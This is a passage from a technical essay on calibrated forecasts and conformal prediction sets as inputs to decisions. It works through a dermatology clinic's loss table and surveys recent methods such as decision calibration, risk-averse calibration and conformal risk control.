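| Patient A | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.40 | Send home |
| Patient B | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 4.34 | Refer |

Both patients have p-values of 0.50 for benign, 0.15 for eczema and 0.05 for melanoma. Any melanoma probability below 5% gives a score above all 19 calibration scores, and so a p-value of 0.05. A larger calibration set would give the two patients different melanoma p-values, but the doctor would still have to recover the probability from each p-value before applying the losses.

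Rescaling the p-values to sum to one makes the problem worse. Suppose the model is certain that a lesion is benign. The p-values are then 1.00, 0.05 and 0.05, and rescaling gives melanoma 0.05/1.10, or 4.5%. Sending the patient home appears to have an expected loss of 4.64, so the doctor refers the patient. Since melanoma's p-value can't fall below 0.05, a clinic that treated rescaled p-values as probabilities would refer every patient.

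Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that, for an agent who minimises expected loss, no signal about the outcome is more useful than its probabilities given what is known, because they are all the agent needs to find the best action. A prediction set does not indicate which of its members are more credible. An agent who knew how often each diagnosis occurs among patients given the set {benign, eczema} could use that set to choose an action, but only by converting it into probabilities.

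### Why acting on a calibrated forecast is the best policy

So far the doctor has treated the model's probabilities as true, but they may not be true for every patient. If they are calibrated, an agent who has only the forecast can do no better than to act as if they were true.

Write f(x) for the forecast given to case x, and v for one particular forecast, such as (0.78, 0.17, 0.05). Calibration for several labels at once means that, among cases with forecast v, each label y occurs with frequency v(y). A policy a assigns an action a(v) to each forecast, and L(a(v), y) is the loss of that action when the outcome is y. Among cases with forecast v, the policy's average loss is

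Σ P(Y = y | f(X) = v) · L(a(v), y) = Σ v(y) · L(a(v), y),

where both sums run over the labels. Calibration gives the equality. The right-hand side is the expected loss that an agent would compute by believing the forecast, and such an agent chooses the action that makes it smallest. No other policy can have a lower average loss for cases with forecast v. Since this is true of every v, no other policy has a lower average loss overall.

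Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, use the names *no surprises* for the result that the agent's average loss is what the forecasts implied, and *no regrets* for the result that no other way of responding to them would have lowered it. Both hold for every loss function, including ones unknown to the forecaster. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that the converse is also true. If a forecast is miscalibrated, some agent could do better by systematically reinterpreting it. Suppose only 1% of the patients with the forecast (0.78, 0.17, 0.05) have melanoma and 19% have eczema. A clinic that believed the forecast would refer them all, with a loss of 4 each, when sending them home would give an average loss of 1.38.

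Unlike the coverage theorem, this one holds only for a calibrated model, so it is useful in practice only if people can produce calibrated forecasts and check their calibration.

### The data that calibration needs

To check calibration directly, the clinic would collect all the patients who received a given forecast and count their diagnoses. If the model gives every patient a slightly different forecast, each group contains one patient. The clinic then has the same problem as in the coin world and the fixed world, where photographs never repeated. The usual measure of miscalibration, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between forecast and frequency. Gopalan and colleagues note that no finite sample is enough to estimate it without further assumptions, even for a yes/no outcome.

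The clinic can group similar forecasts so that it has fewer to check. If probabilities go up in steps of ten percentage points, a yes/no outcome has 11 possible forecasts, three diagnoses have 66, seven have 8,008 and ten have 92,378. At 100 patients per forecast, checking a model with seven diagnoses would take about 800,000 patients.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that any test that can tell a perfectly calibrated forecaster from one far from calibrated needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of labels. The difficulty is calibrating a forecaster while keeping it informative. A clinic that forecast its average rates of benign lesions, eczema and melanoma for every patient would be calibrated, but its forecasts would not distinguish one patient from another.

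Calibration within groups, such as patients of each skin tone, can take even more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed for an average error of ε grows like 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for calibration overall, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data instead of four. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the number of groups grows as the error target shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is still enough.

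One response is to require only *class-wise* calibration, which checks each label's probability separately and needs far less data. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum point out that a forecaster can be calibrated for "cat" and for "dog" and still be wrong about "cat or dog", because errors that average out for each label can add up in the combination. The clinic has the same problem, since the expected loss from sending a patient home is 2 × the eczema probability + 100 × the melanoma probability. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) keeps all the labels together but weakens the measure of error, and examines how much weakening is needed to avoid the exponential data requirement.

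### Calibrating only for the decisions at hand

Zhao and colleagues propose matching the requirement to the decisions the forecasts will be used for. They call a forecaster *decision calibrated* for a family of loss functions if the average loss computed from the forecasts equals the real average loss, for every loss function in the family and every decision rule that is optimal for some member of it. Decision calibration for all loss functions is the same as full calibration. For the family of all loss functions with at most K actions, the number of samples needed grows polynomially in K and in the number of labels.

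The clinic's loss table divides all possible forecasts into a region where sending the patient home is best, one where cream is best and one where referral is best. Expected losses are linear in the probabilities, so straight lines separate the regions. For this table, the clinic only needs the average forecast within each region to match the actual shares of the three diagnoses there. That means checking nine averages, however many different forecasts the model gives.

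Suppose patients in the send-home region have an average melanoma forecast of 1% but an actual rate of 3%. The clinic can correct this by adding two percentage points to all their melanoma forecasts and adjusting their forecasts for the other diagnoses in the same way. Some patients then cross the referral line, which changes the averages in both regions, so the clinic has to check again. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly corrects the worst violation it can find across all loss functions with K actions. It takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds, where ε is the tolerated error, and the corrections do not increase the forecasts' squared error, apart from a small sampling term.

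They tested it on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images in seven categories, with a neural network that was about 90% accurate. In one example, a hospital chose between treating and not treating. Before the correction, its real loss was generally much greater than the loss implied by the forecasts, and afterwards the two almost matched. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions, the gap between predicted and real loss shrank within about five rounds, while the real loss fell only slightly. The correction mainly gave the hospital a better estimate of the loss from its decisions.

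Matching averages within a region is a much weaker condition than full calibration. The averages in the clinic's referral region could still match if all the melanomas there were among the patients with the lowest melanoma forecasts. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) look for the policy a cautious agent should follow, which is the one with the highest worst-case expected utility over all the true frequencies consistent with what the agent knows. With no calibration at all, the clinic would refer everybody, because the loss from referral is never more than 4 and the other actions can lose 100. With decision calibration, they prove that the best policy is to act as if the forecast were correct.

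The first step of the proof is that an agent who believes the forecast has the same expected utility in every case consistent with the guarantee. This is because decision calibration fixes the average outcome in each region, and the agent takes a single action throughout a region. In one of those cases the forecasts are exactly right, and no policy does better than believing them. Any other policy's worst case is therefore at least as bad as the worst case from believing the forecast. A forecaster can be decision calibrated for several agents at once, so each can take the forecast at face value.

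Kiyani and colleagues also studied a weaker kind of calibration, which models with a linear final layer get from ordinary squared-error training. Under this calibration, the cautious policy differs from the policy that trusts the forecast. On a bike-rental dataset, where the actions were staffing levels, the cautious policy had an average utility of 0.463, against 0.474 for trusting the forecast. When they changed the outcomes to lower the utility of trusting the forecast as much as this calibration allows, the cautious policy scored 0.412 against 0.393. A housing dataset gave the same pattern.

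Decision calibration can take more computation than its sample size suggests. Checking it for one known loss table is easy, but checking it for every loss function with K actions requires a search over all the ways of dividing up the space of forecasts. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that this search is as hard as a learning problem that probably has no fast solution. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use a smoothed version of the search. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose calibrating the probability of every group of labels, also with smoothing, which takes polynomial time for a fixed error tolerance.

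The linearity holds automatically for a choice among diagnoses, but for a numerical outcome such as lesion thickness, a forecast of the average is not enough if the loss is nonlinear in thickness. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) therefore describes the outcome through many features instead of one. The data needed even to check decision calibration then grows with the number of features, unless the agents respond smoothly, choosing better actions more often rather than always choosing the best.

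Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, propose a still weaker condition called *utility calibration*. The clinic computes the expected utility of the action it takes for each patient. Among patients whose expected utility falls in any given range, the average utility it actually receives should match the average it expected. This involves one number per patient however many diagnoses there are, so it scales well. The aim is reliable estimates of utility, and Hegazy and colleagues do not claim that the decisions are optimal.

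The clinic's loss table shows how much those two aims can differ. Suppose a faulty model gives every patient a 5% probability of melanoma when none of them has it. The clinic refers them all and both expects and incurs a loss of 4 per patient, so the model has perfect utility calibration even though every referral was unnecessary. Decision calibration would reveal the fault, because the average melanoma forecast among referred patients is 5% and the actual rate is zero.

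A forecast can also predict the average loss correctly only because its errors cancel. Suppose the clinic sends home a group of patients with the forecast (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), which implies an average loss of 1.38. If 70% are actually benign, 29.2% have eczema and 0.8% have melanoma, the average loss is still 1.38. The model predicted that 20% of these patients had a disease and that 5% of those had melanoma, but the true figures are 30% and 2.7%. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, prove that the gap between real and predicted utility splits exactly into one contribution for each branching point in a tree of labels, such as "diseased or not" and then "which disease". Their method checks each contribution separately and corrects only the branches that fail.

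### When the doctor knows more than the forecast

The theorem compares policies that use only the forecast. A doctor who sees the patient usually has other information, and then a perfectly calibrated forecast can lead to worse decisions than the doctor could otherwise make.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the forecast (0.78, 0.17, 0.05) and it is calibrated, so 50 of them have melanoma. The doctor asks each one whether the mole has changed recently. Of the 200 who say yes, 42 have melanoma, and of the 800 who say no, 8 do. Suppose also eczema is equally common in both groups. Acting on the forecast alone means referring everybody, at a total cost of 4,000. If the doctor refers only the patients who say yes, the referrals cost 800 and sending the others home costs 1,072, for a total of 1,872.

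| Policy for the 1,000 patients | Information used | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home | forecast | 5,340 |
| Refer everyone | forecast | 4,000 |
| Refer if the mole has changed | forecast and question | 1,872 |

The doctor can't reach the better policy just by combining the 5% with a general belief that changing moles are dangerous. If the photograph already shows the change, the model may have taken it into account, and the doctor would be counting it twice. If the photograph doesn't show it, the answer is new evidence. The doctor can't tell which is true from the forecast, because it is a calibrated 5% in both cases. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that acting above a cut-off is optimal for a decision-maker who uses only the classifier's calibrated confidence, but that calibration does not always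 make it possible to find the best policy when the decision-maker also has private information.

Hullman and colleagues suggest calibrating for both sources together. The clinic would record both the doctor's and the model's probability of melanoma, and the final forecast would match the frequency of melanoma for each pair of probabilities. This needs more data, but less than calibrating on everything the doctor and the model can see. They also describe the opposite setting, in which the doctor sees only what the model sees. In studies of this setting, statistical prediction has mostly outperformed clinical judgement, and the clinic might do best to automate the decision if the law allowed it.

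Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 blog post, finds the sufficiency of calibration close to a tautology because it assumes an agent who sees only the forecast and judges that agent by expected value. The proof above is only a few lines long and follows almost directly from that assumption. But the assumption holds for some real decisions, such as those of a remote service that receives only a photograph, and private information can make prediction sets less reliable too. The set {benign, eczema} misses 42 of the 200 patients whose moles have changed, a miss rate of 21%.

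### Total losses and single patients

Hullman's post also raises the problem of accountability. A hospital may have to defend one decision about one patient, and two forecasters can both be calibrated while giving that patient different probabilities. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that the model's supplier can give their guarantee to the hospital, which treats many patients, but the hospital can't pass it on to each patient.

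In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that probabilities are for predicting totals. He calls forecasts calibrated on a finite list of cases if they sum to the number of events. If this holds within each group of cases with the same utility, the agent can work out the total utility in advance. The 800 patients without a change in their moles each have a 1% probability of melanoma, so their probabilities sum to 8. If that number is right, the melanomas missed by sending these patients home will lower total utility by 800, although the agent cannot tell from the forecasts which eight patients have melanoma.

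He illustrates this with an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day reduces utility by 1, and being caught without it in the rain reduces utility by 3, so carrying it is best when the probability of rain is above 25%. If it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise at every other forecast level, that rule gives a higher total utility than any other cut-off. This comparison covers only cut-off rules. Over d days there are 2ᵈ ways of choosing when to carry the umbrella, and predicting the total utility of every one would require knowing exactly which days will be wet.

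Past calibration is some evidence of future calibration if the cases come from one population. Höltgen calculates that if forecasts are off by 0.2 on average over a whole population, at most about one in ten samples of 200 would show an average error below 0.05. For samples of 500, the limit is 0.4%. These samples are much smaller than those needed to check full calibration because they test only a single average.

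*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) separates calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to tell cases where an event will happen from cases where it won't. Its example is an image classifier that is right half the time and can decline to answer. A model that gives every image a 50% chance of being classified correctly is calibrated but useless for deciding when to decline. Another calibrated model gives 80% to half the images and 20% to the rest, so answering only for the first half gives 80% accuracy. An overconfident model might give 90% and 70% to the same two halves. It discriminates equally well, and a user with labelled data could find the right cut-off. But a user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted its probabilities would answer for every image, because those probabilities average 80%, and would be right half the time.

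The post concludes that calibration is needed to set a rule without labelled cases, and that discrimination determines how good the best rule can be. In the clinic, the forecasts are calibrated both before and after asking about the mole, but asking improves discrimination and cuts the total loss by more than half. The claim that labelled data can replace calibration applies most easily to a single cut-off on a yes/no event. The clinic chooses among three actions using two separate probabilities, so a score that only ranks patients by risk of melanoma would not be enough.

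Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht argued in 2025 that calibration matters mainly for communication, because it gives people a shared reading of a forecast. Höltgen replies that among forecasters who discriminate equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. Calibrated forecasts, Höltgen adds, also let an agent predict the whole distribution of utilities under each policy, not only the total. The agent may then judge policies by another feature of that distribution, such as the worst single result. With calibrated forecasts, an agent who judged by the worst result would carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain was above zero, and the clinic would refer every patient with any chance of melanoma. Höltgen considers this criterion extreme because it ignores almost everything in the forecast except which outcomes are possible.

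## The case for prediction sets: limiting the risk of a bad outcome

Many people who make high-stakes choices want a standard between the average result and the worst possible one. They are willing to ignore a small share of unlikely outcomes, and they want to know how bad the rest can be. Several recent papers argue that such a person should ask a forecaster for a prediction set, and that also seeing the probabilities behind it would not improve the decision.

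### A floor that usually holds

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, describe an agent who chooses two things. One is a policy, which assigns an action a(x) to each case x. The other is a *utility certificate* ν(x), a floor on the utility the agent expects to get in that case. The certificate is valid if

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

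where u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the outcome is y. Among all valid pairs, the agent wants the one with the highest average certificate. Since the clinic counts losses, a floor under its utility is a cap on its loss. "Cream, with a loss of at most 1" is a certificate that holds for benign lesions and eczema and fails for melanoma.

An agent who knew the true probabilities for each patient could work out each action's *value at risk*, a standard measure in finance. This is the highest utility that the action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the model's probabilities for the clinic's new patient are true and α is 0.10. Sending the patient home keeps the loss within 2 with probability 95%, but within 0 with probability only 78%. Prescribing cream keeps it within 1 with probability 95%, and referral always gives a loss of 4. Cream has the lowest loss limit that holds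 with probability at least 90%, so this agent prescribes it, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with the same probabilities refers the patient.

No method can guarantee this for every individual patient without further assumptions, so Kiyani and colleagues average the guarantee over patients, as conformal prediction does.

### Planning for the worst case in the set

Suppose now that the doctor sees only a prediction set. The *max-min rule* is to take the action whose worst utility over the set is highest. For the clinic, that means the action with the smallest worst loss:

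| α | Prediction set | Worst loss in the set: home / cream / refer | Max-min action | Its expected loss under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | benign, eczema, melanoma | 100 / 100 / 4 | Refer | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | benign, eczema | 2 / 1 / 4 | Cream | 5.78 |
| 0.20 | benign | 0 / 1 / 4 | Send home | 5.34 |

The chosen action's worst loss over the prediction set is a valid certificate, because the true diagnosis is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is, the actual loss can't exceed that worst loss. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives this proof for a single case and notes that an agent who maximises the average needs the whole distribution, while one who maximises value at risk can work from a suitable set.

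Hullman and colleagues note that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, and they see this as another reason to plan for the worst one.

The table also shows that the guarantee does not limit the loss from diagnoses outside the set. At α = 0.10 the set excludes melanoma, so the doctor prescribes cream, and the loss is at most 1 unless the patient has melanoma. But cream has the highest expected loss of the three actions under the model's probabilities, and the doctor would still choose it if the loss for an untreated melanoma were 10,000 instead of 100. As α rises from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.20, the certified loss falls from 4 to 1 to 0 because the doctor ignores more possible diagnoses.

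The clinic therefore has to account for the stakes when it chooses α, using its loss table before it sees the patient. One way is to compare a certain loss of 4 with a loss of 1 that becomes 100 with probability α. The average losses are equal when 1 + 99α = 4, which gives an α of about 3%. If the loss from a missed melanoma were 1,000 instead, α would be about 0.3%. A lower α requires more data, because the clinic would need at least 32 calibration patients to exclude any diagnosis at the 3% level and at least 332 at the 0.3% level.

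Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below one half, no rule for turning sets into actions has a better worst case than max-min. The agent knows only that the sets have 1 − α coverage, and an adversary chooses any data distribution consistent with that. For any set, the adversary can give every patient that set and the diagnosis in it that is worst for the action the agent's rule assigns. The set then always contains the true diagnosis, so the coverage guarantee holds. The agent therefore can't guarantee more than the worst utility of its action over the set, and max-min chooses the action for which that is highest.

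This result is weaker than it may sound, because the adversary always chooses the set with the lowest floor. At the clinic, that is the full set of three diagnoses, where the best floor is a loss of 4. Referring every patient would also limit the loss to 4, so it would be just as good by this criterion. Max-min is preferable because it also gives better floors for the other sets.

Economists have a parallel result for confidence sets, which cover an unknown parameter instead of an outcome. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) considers an analyst who recommends a decision to someone who dislikes unquantified risk and can accept or reject it. It shows that the worst loss of a decision over a 90% confidence set is a valid certificate for that decision. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) points out the similarity to the work of Kiyani and colleagues. It adds that decisions made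 from confidence sets in this way form an essentially complete class, meaning that for any other certified decision there is one of these at least as good.

### Why a set is enough for this agent

Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent who wants to limit the risk of a bad outcome can do as well with a well-designed prediction set as with the full probability distribution, even though the set contains much less information.

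Start with any policy and any valid certificate, including the best pair that an agent with full knowledge could find. For each patient, collect the diagnoses for which the policy's action meets the certificate. For "cream, with a loss of at most 1", they are benign and eczema. The true diagnosis is in this set exactly when the certificate holds, so the set has 1 − α coverage. Cream loses at most 1 anywhere in the set, and the max-min action is at least as good as cream by that measure. An agent who sees only the set can therefore match the original certificate. (If no diagnosis meets the certificate for some patient, the proof adds one for which the best possible utility is attainable, so that the set isn't empty.)

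This result is similar to the theorem about acting on calibrated forecasts, but narrower. A calibrated forecast works for every loss table, whereas the set in this proof comes from a policy designed for one loss table, so a hospital with different treatments would need different sets. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one set of predictions could work for many risk-averse agents with different utilities. The proof also doesn't show that the doctor needs a set. The recommendation "cream, with a loss of at most 1" is just as informative for this agent, and a doctor may find it easier to use.

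### Sets designed around the losses

If the sets are to serve a particular loss table, their design should depend on it. Kiyani and colleagues first work out the best certificate for one patient at each level of coverage. For the clinic's new patient, again taking the model's probabilities as true, there are three stages:

| Coverage for this patient | Action | Certified loss | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
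| Up to 78% | Send home | 0 | benign |
| 78% to 95% | Cream | 1 | benign, eczema |
| Above 95% | Refer | 4 | benign, eczema, melanoma |

Only the average coverage over patients has to reach 1 − α, so the agent must then decide how much coverage each patient gets. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when the features vary continuously, a single number, β, is enough to do this. Each patient gets the coverage t that maximizes the certificate plus βt, so β acts as a reward for coverage, and it is set so that average coverage is exactly 1 − α. For the new patient, moving from sending them home to giving them cream adds 0.17 to coverage and raises the certified loss by 1, which is worthwhile if β is above 1/0.17, or about 5.9. Moving from cream to referral adds 0.05 to coverage and raises the certified loss by 3, which is worthwhile if β is above 60.

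Dividing coverage unequally can greatly lower the average certified loss. Suppose half the clinic's patients are like this one and the other half are harder, with probabilities of 0.40 for benign, 0.30 for eczema and 0.30 for melanoma. Let α be 0.025. If every patient needed 97.5% coverage, the clinic would have to refer them all, with a certified loss of 4. With β set to 20, it refers only the harder patients, who have 100% coverage, and prescribes cream to the others, who have 95%. Average coverage is still 97.5%, and the average certified loss falls to 2.5. But the average expected loss rises from 4 to 4.89, because one in twenty of the patients given cream has melanoma.

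The design can also make a dangerous diagnosis harder to include than a mild one with the same probability, which a doctor might not expect. For a patient with probabilities of 0.90 for benign, 0.05 for eczema and 0.05 for melanoma, the clinic's original score, one minus the model's probability, treats eczema and melanoma alike. Under the design based on losses, eczema enters the set once β exceeds 20, but melanoma enters only once β exceeds 60. Including it means certifying a loss of 4 instead of 1, and the certificate doesn't count the harm from leaving melanoma out.

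As the required coverage rises, ordinary conformal sets can only gain labels, but the best sets for a risk-averse agent can also lose them. Suppose the label "benign" has a probability of 0.45 and two diseases have 0.30 and 0.25. One treatment suits both diseases but would harm a healthy patient. At 45% coverage the best set contains only "benign", and at 55% it contains only the two diseases. Kiyani and colleagues conclude that the usual method, which keeps every label whose score is below a threshold, can't always produce the best sets for such an agent.

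### Risk-Averse Calibration

All this assumed that the probabilities were true. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, *Risk-Averse Calibration* (RAC), uses a model's probabilities only to shape the sets and uses calibration data to secure the coverage:

1. For any value of β, use the model's probabilities to compute each patient's action, certificate and set as above.
2. Give the new patient a candidate diagnosis. Find the smallest β for which the sets contain the right diagnosis for at least a fraction 1 − α of the n calibration patients and the new patient together.
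3. Keep the candidate if it is in the new patient's set at that β. Repeat for each diagnosis.
4. Apply the max-min rule to the diagnoses that remain.

If the patients are exchangeable, the final set has at least 1 − α coverage and the certificate is valid, however bad the model is. At the clinic, where the sets only grow as β rises, the method is conformal prediction with a new nonconformity score, the β at which a diagnosis enters the set. Melanoma has a score of 60 for the new patient. At α = 0.10, the final set includes melanoma only if at least two of the 19 calibration patients had a true diagnosis with a score of 60 or more.

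Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. The best action for each condition had a utility of 10, and doing nothing about pneumonia or COVID-19 had a utility of 0. Ordering more tests had a utility between 4 and 10 whatever the condition. They compared RAC with the max-min rule applied to prediction sets from three ordinary conformal scores, and with expected-utility maximisation using a decision-calibrated model.

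RAC had the highest average certificate at every α and a higher average utility than the other set-based methods. The expected-utility maximiser had the highest average utility of all, but took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. At α = 0.02, RAC reduced that share to below 10%, with a loss of less than 5% in average utility.

A second test used film ratings from one to five stars. Recommending a film had a utility equal to its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. At α = 0.05, RAC made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user rated one or two stars, but its average utility was 15% lower.

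A defender of expected utility could reply that the utilities in this test may explain part of the COVID-19 result. If normal lungs and COVID-19 were the only possibilities, these utilities would make doing nothing the best action whenever the probability of normal lungs was above 57%. They treat a missed COVID-19 case as only 8 points worse than ordering tests. If missing most COVID-19 cases is unacceptable, the utilities understate the harm and should be changed. RAC avoids many of these mistakes without anyone having to assign a number to their harm. That is useful when people can't agree on a number, but the choice of α then implicitly determines how much the harm counts.

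### Counting the losses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets but return to the average loss. They ask which action has the lowest expected loss in the worst case, when all the agent knows is that the true label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α. For an action a and a set S, they prove that the worst case is

in + α · max(out − in, 0),

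where "in" is the largest loss of the action for any label in S, and "out" is the largest for any label outside it. When the worst outside loss is larger, this equals (1 − α) · in + α · out. An adversary would put as much probability as the guarantee allows on the worst label outside the set, and the rest on the worst label inside. The max-min rule of Kiyani and colleagues uses only the "in" term.

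For the clinic's new patient at α = 0.10, with melanoma outside the set, the figures are:

| Action | Worst loss inside | Worst loss outside | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 2 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Cream | 1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Refer | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The best action changes from cream to referral. The formula also gives the 3% break-even from earlier, since cream beats referral for this set only if 1 + 99α is less than 4. For a patient whose set contains only benign, sending them home beats referral only if 100α is less than 4, which means α must be below 4%. With 19 calibration patients, the clinic can't exclude any diagnosis at an α below 5%, so under this rule it would refer every patient, whatever their set. It would need at least 25 calibration patients before any set could justify sending someone home.

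The drawback of not trusting the model's probabilities is that this rule still allows for a 10% chance of melanoma when the model gives a patient a 1% chance and the set leaves melanoma out. The formula also assumes coverage for each patient separately, which ordinary conformal sets don't have. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and use experiments to show that the rule still helps when coverage holds only on average.

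They also design sets for this goal, giving each patient a separate coverage level t. With probability t the loss is at most the action's cap at that coverage, and with probability 1 − t it could be as high as the action's largest possible loss. For the new patient, cream at 95% coverage has a bound of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so referral is better. For a patient with a 1% chance of melanoma, cream at 99% coverage has a bound of 0.99 + 1.00 = 1.99 and beats referral. Their practical algorithm, *Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction* (ROCP), uses the model's probabilities in this way to shape the sets, then calibrates them as RAC does. But it applies a single α to everyone when choosing the action.

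Wang and Dobriban repeated the chest X-ray test. With the original utilities converted to losses, ROCP had slightly higher average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes. When both rules used ordinary conformal sets, their results were nearly identical. Wang and Dobriban then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger α, while ROCP's stayed stable and close to that of the expected-utility maximiser. ROCP also almost eliminated critical mistakes.

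The tenfold change matters so much because, by the formula, it lowers the α above which a patient should have more tests. With the harsher losses, a patient whose set contains only COVID-19 should have more tests instead of quarantine once α exceeds 3.0%. For a set with only pneumonia, tests beat antibiotics above 4.5%, and for a set with only normal lungs, tests beat doing nothing above 6%. With the original losses, these thresholds are all 50% or more, so the two rules agree for these sets at any α a hospital would use.

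A test on driving images gave a similar result. The label recorded whether something was close ahead, to the left or to the right, and a standard object detector supplied the probabilities. ROCP matched or beat every other method on both guaranteed and actual loss, while RAC's actual loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

### A guarantee for each action

A certificate that holds for 90% of patients can fail much more often among those who get a particular treatment. Suppose the clinic refers 800 of 1,000 patients and prescribes cream to the other 200. The loss from referral is 4 whatever the diagnosis, so its certificate never fails. All 100 permitted failures could then be among the patients given cream, half of whom would have melanoma.

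*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the certificate to hold with probability 1 − α among the patients who receive each action. With α = 0.10, at most 20 of the 200 patients given cream could have melanoma, on average. For prediction sets, the corresponding requirement is 1 − α coverage among the patients for whom the max-min rule leads to that action.

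Sets that meet the new requirement always give a valid policy, but the best policy may no longer come from any such sets. The difficulty is that the sets determine who gets cream and must also be reliable for exactly those people. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a safe default action and a specialised one that works well only for a few easy cases. An agent free to choose any policy could use the specialised action only for the easy cases, but one using sets may have to enlarge them or fall back on the default because of cases near the boundary.

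The AC-RAC algorithm replaces the single reward β with one for each action, and fits them all together on the calibration data. Coverage for each action is at least 1 − α. For independent data without ties, it exceeds 1 − α by at most K/((n + 1)p), where K is the number of actions, n is the number of calibration patients, and p is the share of patients who receive that action. For a clinic with three actions and 19 calibration patients, this limit is 75 percentage points for an action that a fifth of patients receive, which is too large to be useful. With 999 calibration patients, it is 1.5 points.

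On the chest X-rays at α = 0.05, AC-RAC was the only method with valid coverage for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never chose it. AC-RAC made fewer critical errors than RAC, but its certificates were slightly lower. Its sets contained 3.373 of the four diagnoses on average, compared with 3.252 for RAC. Sets that large would tell a doctor little about the diagnosis, but they are useful here because the agent needs only the action and the floor.

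### When the action changes the outcome

Many outcomes depend on the decision. A doctor's decision doesn't change whether a patient has melanoma, but prescribing cream affects whether a rash clears up within a month. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each action its own prediction set for the outcome that would follow it, and the agent takes the action whose set has the best worst-case outcome.

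Even if each of these sets has 90% coverage, an agent who compares three treatments and takes the one with the most promising set will tend to choose sets that are wrong in the optimistic direction. If the three sets fail for different patients and the agent always prefers the set that fails, the chosen set could fail for 30% of patients. Zheng and Jin therefore require *policy-coupled coverage*, meaning that the set for the chosen action must contain that action's outcome with probability 1 − α. Under this condition, they prove that the max-min rule is again optimal in the worst case and that well-designed sets again lose nothing.

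The clinic would need records of which treatment each past patient received and how likely that patient was to receive it. The method splits the records into three batches. It uses the first to train a model of the outcomes for each treatment, the second to choose a policy that assigns a treatment to each kind of patient, and the third to calibrate the prediction sets. Calibration uses only patients who received the treatment that the policy would give them, and it gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. This weighting corrects for the way the earlier doctors chose treatments.

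Zheng and Jin tested this on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. A random two thirds received an advertising e-mail, and the outcome was whether a customer visited the company's website. Their method kept coverage close to the target and gave higher certificates than RAC, which ignores the effect of the e-mail. Most of the gain came from smaller sets for customers who got no e-mail when α was small, and from sending e-mails to more people when α was larger. In a simulation with three actions, RAC's coverage fell slightly below the target, so ignoring the effect of the action can also break the guarantee.

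### Controlling the loss without choosing from a set

An agent can also skip the set and calibrate the decision itself. *Conformal risk control* tunes one adjustable setting so that the expected loss stays below a target ε. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and never fall as the setting becomes more aggressive, the agent takes the most aggressive setting for which

(sum of the calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

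The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. Suppose the clinic refers patients whose melanoma probability is above a cut-off, and counts a loss of 1 for each melanoma it fails to refer. With 19 calibration patients and ε = 0.10, it can raise the cut-off as long as it misses at most one of their melanomas. The guarantee averages over all patients, including those without melanoma, so if 5% of patients have melanoma, a clinic that referred nobody would meet the 10% target. A 1% target would rule out referring nobody, but it requires at least 99 calibration patients, and with 99 the clinic could miss none of their melanomas.

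The clinic's full loss table does not fit this method, because raising the cut-off increases the loss for a patient with melanoma from 4 to 100 but lowers it for a patient with a benign lesion from 4 to 0. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases. He proves that the guarantee can be recovered for a stable algorithm, one whose results stay close to those of a reference algorithm that controls the loss when run on all the data, including the new case.

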